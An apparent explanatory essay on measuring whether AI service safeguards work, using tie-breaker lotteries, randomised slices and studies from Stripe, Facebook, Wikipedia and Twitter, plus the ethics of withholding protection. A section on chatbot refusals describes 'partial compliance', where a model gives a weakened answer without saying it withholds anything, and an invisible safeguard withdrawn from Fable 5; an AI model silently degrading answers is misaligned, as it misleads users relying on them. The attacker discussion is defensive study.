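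Their remedy keeps the features of rejected applicants and assumes the worst about their outcomes within stated limits. In a simulated lending problem, it performed nearly as well as it would have with full information, but its accuracy depends on how narrow those limits are. Another approach is to ask experts to judge the unobserved outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for cardiac arrest patients whose recovery nobody could observe, and treats the doctors' judgements as imperfect.

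AI services are in a somewhat better position than card companies because reviewers can read a blocked request and judge whether it was harmful. But they can't see what the model would have answered or whether the user would have acted on it.

### Stripe's randomised slice

Stripe's solution was to let some of the suspicious charges through. Manapat's 2015 abstract, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, proposes adding a small amount of randomness to the live system, and the 2018 talk explains the method with invented numbers. Suppose Stripe scores a million charges and normally blocks those above 50. It now lets a random 5% of these through:

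| Score | Charges | Outcomes observed | Legitimate | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 890,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Each charge in the second row had a 1 in 20 chance of going through, so it gets a weight of 20. The 4,000 fraudulent ones represent 80,000. Precision is 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%. Recall is 80,000 out of an estimated 90,000 cases of fraud, or 89%. For training and validation, Stripe leaves out the charges it blocked and gives the same weight of 20 to those it let through at random, so the data resemble what it would have collected without blocking.

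Real fraud is much rarer. Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineering article from about 2023, puts it at roughly 1 in 1,000 payments and says the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. Suppose it also catches 80% of fraud. A million payments would then produce about 1,800 blocks, and a 5% slice would let through about 90 of them, 40 of them fraudulent. The estimated precision would be 44%, give or take about 10 points. That is tolerable for a company with billions of payments, but a small service would have to wait a long time for a useful estimate.

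Letting through a uniform 5% also spends much of the fraud budget on charges that are almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe therefore lowered the chance of letting a charge through as the score rose. In Manapat's example, the chance is 0.3 at a score of 55 and 0.2 at 65, and at 100 it may be only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The software logs this chance for every charge, just as the treatment probability is logged in a tie-breaker experiment.

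Manapat shows the calculation with four charges that went through. Two scored below 50, at 10 and 45, and had to go through, so each has a weight of 1. One scored somewhat above 50 and had a chance of 0.25, for a weight of 4. The last scored 65 and had a chance of 0.2, for a weight of 5. The charges at 45 and 65 were fraudulent. The weights are enough to evaluate the current cutoff and two others:

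| Block above | Total weight blocked | Fraudulent weight blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Four charges are too few to prove anything. To estimate the uncertainty with real data, Manapat recommends bootstrapping, which means drawing as many records as the log holds, at random and with repeats, and recalculating the result. After a thousand rounds, the spread of the results shows how far the estimate might be off. Stripe has to randomise whole payment sessions, just as a chat service has to randomise whole accounts, because a fraudster may try one card ten times in a row.

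### A slice compared with a band

One proposal is for an AI operator to run a randomised slice after its tie-breaker experiment ends, permanently withholding the safeguard from a small random share of the cases that would normally get it. Stripe's slice covers every score above the cutoff, including the highest, rather than only a limited band. A permanent slice would also let the operator notice if a warning loses its effect as users get used to it, or if a new classifier sends it to different people.

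However, randomising at uneven odds takes more conversations to reach the same precision. The earlier plan used 3,720 conversations at even odds, with the safeguard withheld from 1,860. If the operator withholds it from only 5%, the same precision takes about 22,900 conversations, of which about 1,150 go without. Fewer people lose protection, but the experiment needs six times as much traffic. It is therefore better to use a band to get a first answer quickly and a slice to check later whether that answer still holds.

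Stripe tracked precision and recall over the previous 90 days, and its first chart jumped around wildly. A charge that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of going through has a weight of 10,000, and the figures lurched whenever such a charge entered or left the 90-day window. A common formula shows how badly unequal weights reduce the information in a sample:

equivalent number of equally weighted records = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

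If 5,000 charges each have a weight of 20, the effective sample size is 5,000. Adding one charge with a weight of 10,000 lowers it to about 119. An operator can avoid this by setting a minimum chance of withholding the safeguard, such as 1%. If even 1% is too dangerous at the highest scores, it is better to leave those scores out of the slice and say that the estimate doesn't cover them.

The estimates are also delayed, because disputes can take weeks to arrive. Manapat waited about 60 days before using a month's charges for validation. A chat operator that tracks each account for a day would get results much sooner.

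### Choosing a new cutoff

Stripe could evaluate a cutoff of 40 even though it had never blocked a charge scoring 45. It only needed to know which charges were fraudulent, since blocking a fraudulent charge always prevents the fraud. A warning may not prevent harm, because people may ignore it. To learn whether to warn people at 0.75, the operator needs some conversations at that score with a warning and some without. The tie-breaker band provides both, but a slice that only withholds warnings above 0.80 provides no conversations at 0.75 with a warning.

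Cho and colleagues point out that moving a cutoff changes the treatment only for cases between the old and new values, so the analysis can ignore the rest. In the first table of this section, lowering the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.75 would add 1,100 warnings and prevent about 44 harmful requests, or 4 per 100 warnings. If warnings are worth the interruption only when they prevent at least 3 harmful requests per 100, the net gain is 1 per 100, or about 11 harmful requests.

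The standard error is 1.8 per 100, however, so the change could easily be a mistake. Cho and colleagues would adopt a new cutoff only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the gain is above zero. With a 5% risk of error, the lower end is about −2 per 100, so the operator would keep the old cutoff. If the estimate stayed the same, the operator would need about nine times as many conversations to justify the change.

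Trying many cutoffs and picking the best makes mistakes more likely. If ten changes are all worthless and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes at the 5% level. Tests of neighbouring cutoffs share many of the same cases, which lowers this figure, but not to 5%. Cho and colleagues use a random 20% of the data to choose promising cutoffs and test those on the remaining 80%. When they test several, they widen the confidence intervals enough to keep the chance of any false success at 5%.

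They tested the method against an earlier one on two simulated datasets and on records from a French experiment that compared public and private job counselling for 33,797 unemployed people. With a 5% risk of error allowed, their method found a better cutoff more than twice as often as the earlier one in the simulations and about 50% more often with the French data. The method had the right type of prediction model in the simulations, so the French result is probably the better guide to what an operator would gain.

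The same caution applies to testing new classifiers. Stripe can evaluate any number of candidate models on the same slice, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares only two, and Manapat considers this a major advantage. He credits the idea to research on advertising, probably *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), which used Bing's ad system to show how to predict the effects of a change before making it. But an operator that scores fifty candidates on one slice and deploys the best will tend to overestimate how good it is, and should measure it again on charges or conversations not used to choose it.

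## What have comparable studies found?

No AI company appears to have published a tie-breaker test of one of its safeguards. The closest evidence comes from Facebook, Wikipedia and Twitter, where researchers measured what happens after a classifier's score triggers a deletion, a flag or a prompt. Those studies either compared cases on the two sides of a fixed cutoff or randomised who received the intervention among everyone above it.

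### Deleting comments on Facebook

Facebook scores comments from 0 to 1 with a classifier for violence and incitement. If a comment scores above one cutoff, Facebook hides it, so other people see it only if they change a setting to show all comments. If it scores above a higher cutoff, Facebook deletes it and warns the writer. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used these cutoffs to measure whether either action changes what people write next. Their data covered 412 million public comments in English by 1.3 million American adults, from June to August 2022.

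For each person, the Facebook study took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a cutoff, and compared people just above the cutoff with people just below it. The cutoffs don't fully determine which comments are deleted, because other users can report a comment that scored too low for automatic deletion, and other systems can exempt one that scored high enough. The study therefore divided the jump in later behaviour at the cutoff by the jump in deletions, the same ratio used to correct an experiment when some people don't get the treatment they were assigned.

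The study measured later violations by counting how many of each person's later comments Facebook hid or deleted. Among people with no recent violation, having a comment deleted lowered this count by 0.117 in the first seven days, which is about half the average of 0.23 for people just below the cutoff.

Some of that drop came from people writing less. They posted 4.6 fewer comments that week, a fall of about 35% from the average of 13 just below the cutoff. If their comments had otherwise stayed the same, violations would also have fallen by about 35%. Violations fell by more than that, so their comments seem to have become either milder or harder for Facebook's moderation to catch, since the study counts only violations that Facebook acted on.

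The next table shows the results for longer periods, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Days after the deletion | People | Change in comments | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 162,149 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) |
| 14 | 112,793 | −5.7 (−9.3 to −2.2) | −0.144 (−0.197 to −0.090) |
| 21 | 84,592 | −4.0 (−9.4 to 1.5) | −0.196 (−0.270 to −0.123) |
| 28 | 60,175 | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) |

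Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that people gradually return to commenting as much as before but keep breaking the rules less. Both conclusions are firmer than the table justifies. Each row is a running total since the deletion, so the first week's shortfall of 4.6 would remain even if people went back to commenting normally, unless they later wrote more than usual. The 28-day interval includes that shortfall, a larger one and none. Violations fell by 0.117 in the first week and by only about 0.08 more over the next three weeks, so much of the effect may have come early.

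People with an earlier violation were also barred from posting for 24 hours, which the study excluded from the follow-up. Their violations fell by 0.107 over seven days and 0.277 over 28 days, although the interval around the 28-day estimate is wide (0.072 to 0.483). Deletion seems to reduce violations among repeat offenders too, but the suspension may have caused part of the drop.

In threads with at most 20 comments, deletion also reduced later violations by other people. It prevented about 0.95 later violations, compared with an average of 1.5 in threads just below the cutoff. Without the deleted comment's author, the estimate was 0.88. In longer threads, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether violations rose or fell. This benefit is probably the one that carries over least to chatbots, where most conversations have only one human participant.

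Hiding a comment had almost no effect on its writer's later violations. Among 723,278 people with no recent violation, violations over seven days rose by an estimated 0.007, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.026. That rules out a reduction even a tenth as large as the one from deletion. Deletion may reduce violations more because it comes with a warning, so the writer knows about it. Hiding may still stop other people seeing the comment, which is its main purpose.

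Two checks support the comparison. Scores didn't bunch on either side of the cutoffs, and the same analysis of people's behaviour before the comment found no clear jump at the cutoffs.

### What a lottery would have added

The study measures each action only at its own cutoff, so it can't tell Facebook whether to start deleting milder comments.

It also compares deletion with hiding rather than with inaction, because Facebook had already hidden the comments just below the deletion cutoff. The near-zero effect of hiding comes from comments with lower scores, so the two results can't be added together to conclude that deletion would cut violations by 0.117 compared with inaction. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that hiding might do more at a higher score, in which case their figure underestimates the effect of deletion compared with inaction.

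A tie-breaker design could have randomly chosen whether to hide or delete comments scoring within 0.05 of the deletion cutoff. Facebook would then have learned the average effect across that range, and whether it differed between the lower and upper halves, without relying on a fitted trend. The design would also have avoided the researchers' main worry about experiments, that some people would go unmoderated. Based on Kluger and Owen's multiple of 2.8, about 58,000 people could have given the same precision at the cutoff as the study's 162,000, provided the best window for the estimate fitted inside the randomized range.

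Facebook could also have used a lottery to delete some comments with a warning and others without one, to test whether people change their behavior because they lose the comment or because they learn that they broke a rule.

### Two studies of the same flags

On Wikipedia, a machine-learning system called ORES estimates the probability that an edit is damaging, and a tool called RCFilters uses three cutoffs to flag edits as "maybe", "likely" or "very likely" damaging. Volunteers who see the flag decide whether to undo, or "revert", the edit. An AI service that sends risky conversations to human reviewers works similarly.

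TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020. They compared edits scoring within 0.03 of each cutoff and counted how many another person reverted within 48 hours. Their model gives these ranges for the English edition:

| Flag | Reverted just below the cutoff | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|
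| Maybe damaging | 5.5% to 5.8% | 16.8% to 17.7% |
| Likely damaging | 24.3% to 25.8% | 46.1% to 48.7% |
| Very likely damaging | 72.1% to 73.5% | 79.5% to 81.0% |

The smaller jump at the top is also the least trustworthy, because some editions run bots that automatically revert edits above that cutoff.

The flags had the most effect on edits that volunteers would otherwise have overlooked. At the lowest cutoff, the revert rate rose from 4.6% to 14.3% for registered editors and from 13.5% to 19.2% for unregistered editors. Volunteers already watch unregistered editors closely, so they learn less from a flag. An AI safeguard could likewise add little where another defence already catches the harm.

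To check whether many of the additional reverts were mistakes, the researchers measured the share of reverts that a third person undid. For unregistered editors at the "likely" cutoff, this share fell slightly, from 3.08% to 2.81%, so the flag doesn't seem to have encouraged careless reverts.

Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, applied nearly the same method to about 4 million edits in 17 of these editions and found much smaller effects. The revert rate rose by about 3 percentage points at the top cutoff. At the other two, their estimates work out at less than one point, compared with about 11 and 22 in the earlier study. Wang and Zhu didn't reproduce the size of the effects, but Hill writes in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2026), a post on his blog copyrighteous, that they "replicated much of our work".

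One possible explanation is that Wikipedia changed its cutoffs over time. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used server records to find the cutoff in force when each edit was made. Wang and Zhu describe a separate cutoff for each filter and edition, but no changes over time. If they assigned an outdated cutoff to some edits, flagged edits would appear on both sides of that cutoff and the jump would shrink. A log of each case's treatment probability would prevent this.

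The larger estimates are also open to doubt because RCFilters doesn't show the "maybe damaging" flag unless volunteers turn it on. It would be surprising if a flag that many of them never see tripled the revert rate.

Wang and Zhu also found that the effect depended on the size of the community. In small editions, the lowest flag raised the revert rate by about 2.4 points, and the highest had no clear effect. In large editions, the highest flag raised it by about 3.6 points, and the lowest had almost no effect. They suggest that volunteers in large communities concentrate on the worst vandalism because they have more edits to check. The effect of a safeguard that relies on human reviewers may likewise depend on how busy they are.

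### A prompt before an offensive reply

Twitter tested a milder intervention in a randomized experiment. When someone was about to post a reply that its classifier scored as offensive, a prompt gave them the chance to edit the reply, delete it or send it unchanged. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports the results for 219,052 people over six weeks. Each person entered the experiment the first time they wrote an English reply that scored above the cutoff, and was randomly assigned to see prompts or no prompts for the rest of it.

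Twitter ran a randomised controlled trial, not a tie-breaker, among people whose replies scored above the cutoff. It withheld the prompt from half of them, however high their replies scored. The result therefore covers the highest-scoring replies as well as those just above the cutoff, but it can't show whether a lower cutoff would work. Human raters judged 95% of a sample of eligible replies to be toxic, so Twitter probably had room to lower the cutoff.

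People in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the average of 6.20 in the other group. The total number of replies didn't change significantly, so the prompt doesn't seem to have driven people away from conversations.

The classifier that triggered the prompt also counted the offensive replies, so the count could fall because people learned to fool the classifier, even if their replies were no less offensive. Of the replies that triggered a prompt, people sent 69% unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. In a sample of 100 revisions, the researchers judged 37 less offensive than the original and 3 more offensive. Another 18 only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks.

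Disguised replies can explain only a small part of the measured drop of 0.40 replies per person. There were about 1.9 prompts per person, so disguised revisions came to about 0.08 replies per person. Human raters, who didn't know the original text, judged about a third of revised replies to be inoffensive. Those revisions and the cancellations account for a drop of about 0.31 per person, and the prompted group also wrote about 0.12 fewer eligible replies per person. Together these roughly equal the measured drop, so most of it was probably real.

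The prompt also had some effect on later behaviour. The number of people who wrote at least two eligible replies was 4.3% lower in the prompted group, and the number who wrote at least five was 12.9% lower. (The paper's discussion gives the second figure as 20%, which doesn't match its counts.) Other people's replies to the prompted group's eligible tweets were also slightly less likely to be offensive (2.9%, compared with 3.1% for the other group).

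Prompts seem to have less effect the more often people see them. People cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt, but at later prompts they cancelled a smaller share and were more likely to send the reply unchanged. An operator that tested a warning for only a few days might therefore overestimate its long-term value.

Deletion on Facebook appears to have changed later behaviour much more than the prompt did on Twitter. The comparison is rough because the platforms, content and outcome measures all differ, but the size of the effect strongly affects how many conversations an experiment needs. The earlier plan for a chat service assumed that a safeguard would reduce harm from 6% to 4% of conversations, which required 3,720 conversations in the band. If the safeguard halved harm, as deletion roughly did, the operator would need only about 1,500. If it reduced harm by 6.4%, as the prompt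 did, the operator would need about 116,000. With 0.05% of traffic in the band, collecting that many would take about 230 million conversations in total.

### How people judge a chatbot's refusal

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied how people react to different kinds of refusal from a chatbot. Each of the 480 participants rated eight answers. Before each answer, they read a request and imagined making it with either an innocent or a malicious motive. For example, one request was for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted book or to turn into something offensive.

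A language model wrote the answers in advance, each in one of five styles. In the first three, it refused directly, explained its refusal, or suggested a safer topic. In the fourth, *partial compliance*, it gave general information without usable details and didn't say that it was withholding anything. In the fifth, it answered in full.

Participants liked full answers best, even when the motive they were assigned to imagine was malicious. Partial compliance came next. Compared with a full answer, it lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did. The assigned motive had very little effect on ratings. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should put more effort into how a model refuses and less into detecting intent.

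The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The study had no risk score, and participants couldn't retry, switch to another chatbot or use the answer for anything. It shows which answers people find pleasant, but not which ones prevent harm. The researchers also couldn't check whether participants stayed in their assigned roles.

Another drawback of partial compliance is that it gives people a weakened answer without telling them, as did the invisible safeguard that Anthropic withdrew from Fable 5. Participants with no real use for an answer had little reason to mind, but someone relying on it for work might.

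An operator could test the same styles in a tie-breaker experiment. Inside the band, the operator would randomly give either a direct refusal or a partial answer with a clear notice that it omits details, then count retries, dangerous help and lost legitimate use over the following day. The ratings from Zheng and colleagues give a reason to try this proposal but no estimate of the result.

### A lottery for scholarships

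Li and Owen list college scholarships among past uses of the tie-breaker design. In Nebraska, the Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation pays for students from low-income families to attend public colleges and universities. For the experiment, it guaranteed awards to its highest-scoring applicants, rejected the lowest-scoring ones and held a lottery for those in between.

*Marginal Effects of Merit Aid for Low-Income Students* (Angrist, Autor and Pallais, 2021) followed applicants in the lottery. Among those aiming for a four-year college, winning an award raised the share who completed a bachelor's degree by about 8 percentage points. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that assesses education research, counted 6,485 students and gave the study its highest rating because students had been assigned at random and few were missing from the results.

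The gains came mostly from applicants who would otherwise have been unlikely to start a four-year degree. *Effects of College Merit Scholarships on Low-Income Students* (2021), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, adds that the awards were most helpful to students with the least academic preparation and the greatest family disadvantage.

If the foundation's scores reflect academic preparation, the benefit of an award falls as the score rises. In the two-line model, β₃ would then be negative, and the guaranteed awards may have gone to the applicants who needed them least. The experiment can't confirm this for the highest scorers, because they all received awards. But it gives the foundation a reason to question its ranking, which it couldn't have found by looking only at how well its scholarship holders did.

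## When may a safeguard be withheld at random, and what remains if it may not?

The Nebraska lottery disadvantaged only the applicants who lost it, but withholding a safeguard at random may harm people who have never used the service. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues raised this concern about experiments on Facebook's moderation, where comments that stay up may harm the people who read them. They added that malicious users could exploit the randomisation to post harmful content. Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, had also decided against an experiment when they studied r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. They didn't want to change at random which comments the moderators deleted, because that could disrupt a community that worked well.

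Twitter withheld its prompt from half of the people whose replies scored above the cutoff. Katsaros and colleagues report that Twitter's privacy, policy, legal and research departments reviewed the plan first. The review included a red-team exercise, in which staff look for ways an adversary could abuse a plan.

### Testing the replies

The existing rule is arbitrary near the cutoff, but if a warning prevents harm on both sides, that is a reason to warn everyone there rather than to randomize. A lottery is a fair way to share something scarce, such as scholarships or human reviewers' time, but software can show a warning to everyone. The argument for randomizing also weakens with distance from the cutoff, because in a band from 0.70 to 0.90, the difference between 0.71 and 0.89 probably isn't arbitrary.

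A tie-breaker design also keeps the safeguard for the highest scores. *Multivariate Tie-breaker Designs* (2022) presents the design as an option when ethical concerns rule out a full trial. The design protects better against likely harms than against severe ones, because a risk score measures how likely harm is, not how severe. A conversation with a 75% chance of being about nerve agents is more dangerous than one with a 95% chance of being about insults, but the design would randomly decide whether the first gets the safeguard and always apply it to the second.

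Some cases below the cutoff gain protection, about as many as lose it in the earlier plan. But the potential victims in the two groups are different people, and the operator could extend the safeguard to cases below the cutoff without taking it away from anyone. The gain offsets the loss only if the safeguard has a drawback, such as interrupting legitimate users, that prevents the operator from giving it to both groups.

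The most convincing reply is that without an experiment, a useless or harmful safeguard could run for years, interrupting people while the operator believed it had dealt with the problem. The commission behind the Belmont Report, a founding American document on research ethics, accepted in 1979 that "even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful". *Clip-OGD* (2023), a paper on experimental design, quotes this passage. Hiding comments on Facebook had almost no effect on what their writers did next, so operators can't assume that a safeguard will change behavior. But this reply holds only while the safeguard's effect is in doubt.

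### Attackers and the lottery

Randomizing once per account stops attackers from retrying a request until it gets through. But an attacker with five accounts in the band still has a 97% chance that at least one is exempt from the safeguard, and can then send every request from that account. Randomization lets more requests through only in the range from 0.80 to 0.90, because requests scoring below 0.80 already got through and those scoring above 0.90 never do.

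The operator can make the experiment further resistant to abuse by enrolling only accounts that existed before it began, so that nobody can get new draws by opening new accounts. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment on the social media platform TipTop that excluded later arrivals, though not for security. The operator can also end each exemption after a day and keep the dates and edges of the band secret. An attacker who already owns many old accounts remains a problem, so a red-team exercise like Twitter's is worth running.

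### Why doubt about the score isn't enough

Medical researchers face the same question when they give a treatment to only some patients. The usual answer is *clinical equipoise*, which the ethicist Benjamin Freedman introduced in 1987. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* summarises it as genuine uncertainty among the relevant experts about how a new treatment compares with the standard one. Under that condition, researchers don't knowingly put anyone in the trial at a disadvantage.

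The uncertainty that justifies withholding a safeguard at random has to be about the safeguard's effect. Suppose experts agree that a warning cuts further harmful requests from 12% to 8% at every score in the band, with little downside for users. Even if the classifier is so poor that conversations scored 0.74 are no safer than those scored 0.86, withholding 100 warnings still leads to about four more harmful requests. Now suppose the classifier measures each conversation's risk perfectly, but experts disagree about whether the warning deters people or provokes them. Then nobody can say in advance which arm will be worse off.

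The philosopher Douglas MacKay extends the idea to public policy in *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs*. His main case is a 2010 trial in which New York City randomly gave or denied applicants help with rent arrears and other services meant to keep them out of homeless shelters. Critics said that the programme already worked and that denying it was unethical. MacKay argues that a government may not include a trial arm that experts know to be worse than the best proven policy it could justly and sustainably run. This standard is stricter than a comparison with current practice. By analogy, an operator that has never had a safeguard couldn't justify an unprotected arm if a proven safeguard were available.

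The analogy is imperfect because MacKay derives the principle from what governments owe their residents, and an AI company isn't a government. A company may still have its own duties. The UK's Online Safety Act, for example, requires the services it covers to take proportionate measures against illegal content.

Experts may also agree about one outcome and disagree about another. MacKay, in *Policy Equipoise and Interventional Superiority*, asks whether an intervention counts as superior in that situation. For example, they may agree that a warning prevents some fraud but disagree about whether that justifies interrupting thousands of legitimate users. I would be wary of calling this equipoise, were the victims and the users different people;

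 the person who loses money to a fraudster gains nothing from other people's convenience. An operator should therefore look for doubt about the harm itself, or for harm too small to matter much.

Finally, the experiment must be able to settle the doubt. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* credits this requirement to Nicolas Fillion. The earlier plan needed 3,720 conversations for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harm from 6% to 4%. With 400, the chance is about 15%, so the operator would withhold the safeguard from 200 people and probably still not settle the doubt.

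### When one missed case could be catastrophic

Suppose the safeguard blocks help with biological weapons, and the earlier plan removes it from 930 conversations above the old cutoff. Suppose also that one in a million such conversations, if unblocked, would lead to an attack that killed 100,000 people. Removing these blocks would then create about a 1 in 1,100 chance of an attack, and the expected number of deaths would be 93. New blocks below the cutoff might prevent some deaths, but the operator can add those blocks without removing any others.

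The experiment would almost certainly miss this harm. Most likely no attack would follow in either arm, and the average effect over the band would reflect only common, milder outcomes. If none of the 1,860 unprotected conversations led to an attack, the operator could say with 95% confidence only that the attack rate was below about 1 in 620, which is roughly 1,600 times the assumed rate. No average over the band can justify withholding the block, because the most important outcome is too rare to show up in it.

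Equipoise doesn't justify withholding the block at random either. Experts may doubt that the block achieves much, since attackers might find the same help elsewhere, but hardly anyone thinks that removing it makes an attack less likely. The operator should keep such topics out of any lottery that withholds protection. If its classifier can't reliably separate them from milder ones, the operator shouldn't run that lottery.

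### Consent, disclosure and minors

American research rules define a human subject as someone researchers interact with or whose private information they obtain. A person who loses money to a fraudster helped by a chatbot usually does not meet this definition. *The Menlo Report* (2012), written by a working group with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, adapts the Belmont principles to computing research. It argues that researchers should protect anyone their work might harm, even people who are not subjects.

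The Menlo group also explains when an ethics board may waive the subjects' own consent. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm subjects' rights or welfare, the study must be impracticable without the waiver, and subjects should get an explanation afterwards where appropriate. An experiment that withholds a warning about mild insults might qualify, but one that withholds protection against serious harm would not, because it involves more than minimal risk.

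Online platforms often rely on weaker forms of consent. TipTop's users had accepted random assignment in the terms and conditions but, according to *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, didn't know they were in an experiment. *AppealMod* (2023) tested a new process for appealing against bans on r/pics, a Reddit forum, without telling users. The forum's moderators gave "proxy consent" for them, but the process was meant to reduce the moderators' own workload, so they had a conflict of interest. An AI company that consents on behalf of its users has the same conflict, which is a good reason to let someone outside the product team decide. Neither form of consent covers a victim who has never used the service, whose only protection is a limit on the expected harm.

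Secrecy can also make a community lose trust in researchers. According to *Outer Limits* (2026), the moderators of r/ChangeMyView reported an unauthorised experiment in which researchers posted AI-generated comments without telling or consulting the community. An operator can avoid some of this distrust by announcing that it sometimes tests safeguards near their cutoffs, without giving dates or scores, and publishing the results afterwards. The Menlo group notes that ethics boards often require researchers to notify people after the study and let them have their data destroyed.

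Minors need more protection because they can't give full consent. The simplest policy is to keep every account that may belong to a minor under the ordinary rule, with no lottery. The results then don't apply to minors, but the operator can study minors separately in a simulation. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, ran such a study in *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026), a randomised trial of safer profile settings on a mock social media feed. The trial had 8,918 participants, including 5,717 children, and people of all ages mostly kept the safer settings. Ofcom had cautioned in *Evaluating online safety measures* (2024) that such mock-ups show the direction of an effect better than its size. Excluding minors' accounts also doesn't protect children whom an adult user is targeting, so topics such as grooming should stay out of the lottery too.

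### Caps and stopping rules

Before the experiment starts, the operator should cap how many cases go without the safeguard (1,860 in the earlier plan) and how long any one account goes without it (a day).

The operator should also decide when to stop the experiment early. In medicine, as MacKay explains, investigators must end a trial once the evidence convinces the experts that one treatment is better. Suppose the operator plans five checks and stops if the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the safeguard did nothing, falls below the earlier threshold of 1.6%. At the second check, each arm has 744 conversations, and harm has followed 60 of those without the safeguard and 30 of those with it. The p-value is about 0.1%, so the operator stops and gives everyone in the band the safeguard. As a result, 1,116 conversations that would have gone without the safeguard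 now get it. However, experiments that stop on a large difference tend to overestimate the effect.

The experiment should also stop after a single serious case, such as an unprotected user getting instructions for a weapon because the topic filter failed. The operator needs to define such cases in advance. The Menlo group found it unclear what counts as a "serious adverse event" in computing research.

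Some designs cap the number of people who get the worse treatment by shifting the odds towards whichever treatment is doing better. *Randomized Adaptive Sequential Allocation and the Limits of Bounded Exposure* (2026) describes a design by Bhandari and colleagues in which, if one treatment really is better, that number stays bounded however large the trial grows. But once the group getting the worse treatment stops growing, it adds no more precision to the comparison. The treatment probability also changes during the trial, so the operator has to log it for every case and weight the results accordingly.

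### Alternatives that withhold less

In its 2024 paper, which sets out ideas for debate rather than a settled position, Ofcom warned that an experiment might harm people in the group without a safety measure. Where that is a risk, it suggested testing different versions of the measure against each other, or comparing outcomes before and after the measure is introduced. Ofcom's *Evaluating the wellbeing impacts of the Online Safety Act* describes randomised trials as feasible for specific interventions and recommends risk assessments.

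Comparing two active safeguards is the smallest compromise. Everyone in the band gets some protection, but the operator doesn't learn whether either safeguard is better than nothing. Doubt about the safeguards' effects still matters, because replacing a proven block with an untested warning withholds the block. For the most dangerous topics, the operator can block every request and randomise only the message that explains why.

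If the operator adds the safeguard at random only below the cutoff, nobody loses protection and attackers get no new opportunity, but the operator learns little about the cases the safeguard already covers.

A regression discontinuity analysis doesn't change how anyone is treated, but it is less precise than a lottery and measures the effect only at the existing cutoff. Human moderators' delays allow another comparison, which Srinivasan and colleagues used on Reddit. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for software that acts immediately.

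### Learning from changes in the cutoff

Operators also sometimes change their cutoffs. Suppose the chat service lowers its cutoff from 0.80 to 0.75 at the start of June. Among conversations scoring between those values, the share followed by another harmful request falls from 12% in May to 9% in June. Among conversations scoring from 0.70 to 0.75, which get no warning in either month, it falls from 9% to 8%. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the warning accounts for 2 of the 3 percentage points. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*.

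The comparison corrects for events that affect both groups equally, such as an election. But operators often move a cutoff for a reason. If this operator was responding to a wave of attacks scoring around 0.77, and the attackers lost interest in June, we would wrongly credit the warning with the drop in attacks. The comparison also fails if the operator retrained the classifier at the same time.

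The operator could avoid the first problem by choosing each day's cutoff at random from 0.75 and 0.80, which never removes existing protection. But all conversations with similar scores on the same day would share one draw. Eckles and colleagues expect such shared assignments to reduce precision substantially. For example, if 100 conversations a day fall between the two cutoffs for 60 days, and outcomes from the same day have a correlation of 0.05, the 6,000 conversations provide as much information as about 1,000 independent ones.

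### Using noise in the score

Some classifiers give the same text a different score on each run. Eckles and colleagues treat this kind of noise as a source of random assignment, as they did with the blood counts of HIV patients. Their method could be applied to a safeguard, but this is a proposal.

Suppose a conversation's underlying score, its average over many readings, is 0.80, but any single reading is equally likely to be 0.78 or 0.82. If the cutoff is 0.80, whether the user sees a warning depends only on chance. Conversations with the same underlying score therefore fall on both sides of the cutoff.

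The operator still can't simply compare the conversations logged at 0.82 with those logged at 0.78. Some of those at 0.82 have an underlying score of 0.84 and happened to come out low, and some of those at 0.78 have an underlying score of 0.76 and came out high. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that 0.76, 0.80 and 0.84 are the only underlying scores and that the log shows:

| Logged score | Warning | Conversations | Followed by another harmful request |
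|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | No | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.78 | No | 1,500 | 160 |
| 0.82 | Yes | 800 | 70 |
| 0.86 | Yes | 300 | 30 |

The rates at 0.82 and 0.78 are 8.8% and 10.7%, so the warning seems to prevent about 2 harmful requests per 100 conversations. Knowing the noise allows a fairer comparison:

1. Every conversation logged at 0.74 has an underlying score of 0.76. Such conversations are equally likely to come out at 0.78, so about 1,000 of those logged at 0.78 are of the same kind, and about 100 of them led to another harmful request.

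2. Subtracting these from the row for 0.78 leaves 500 unwarned conversations with an underlying score of 0.80. Another harmful request followed 60 of them, or 12%.

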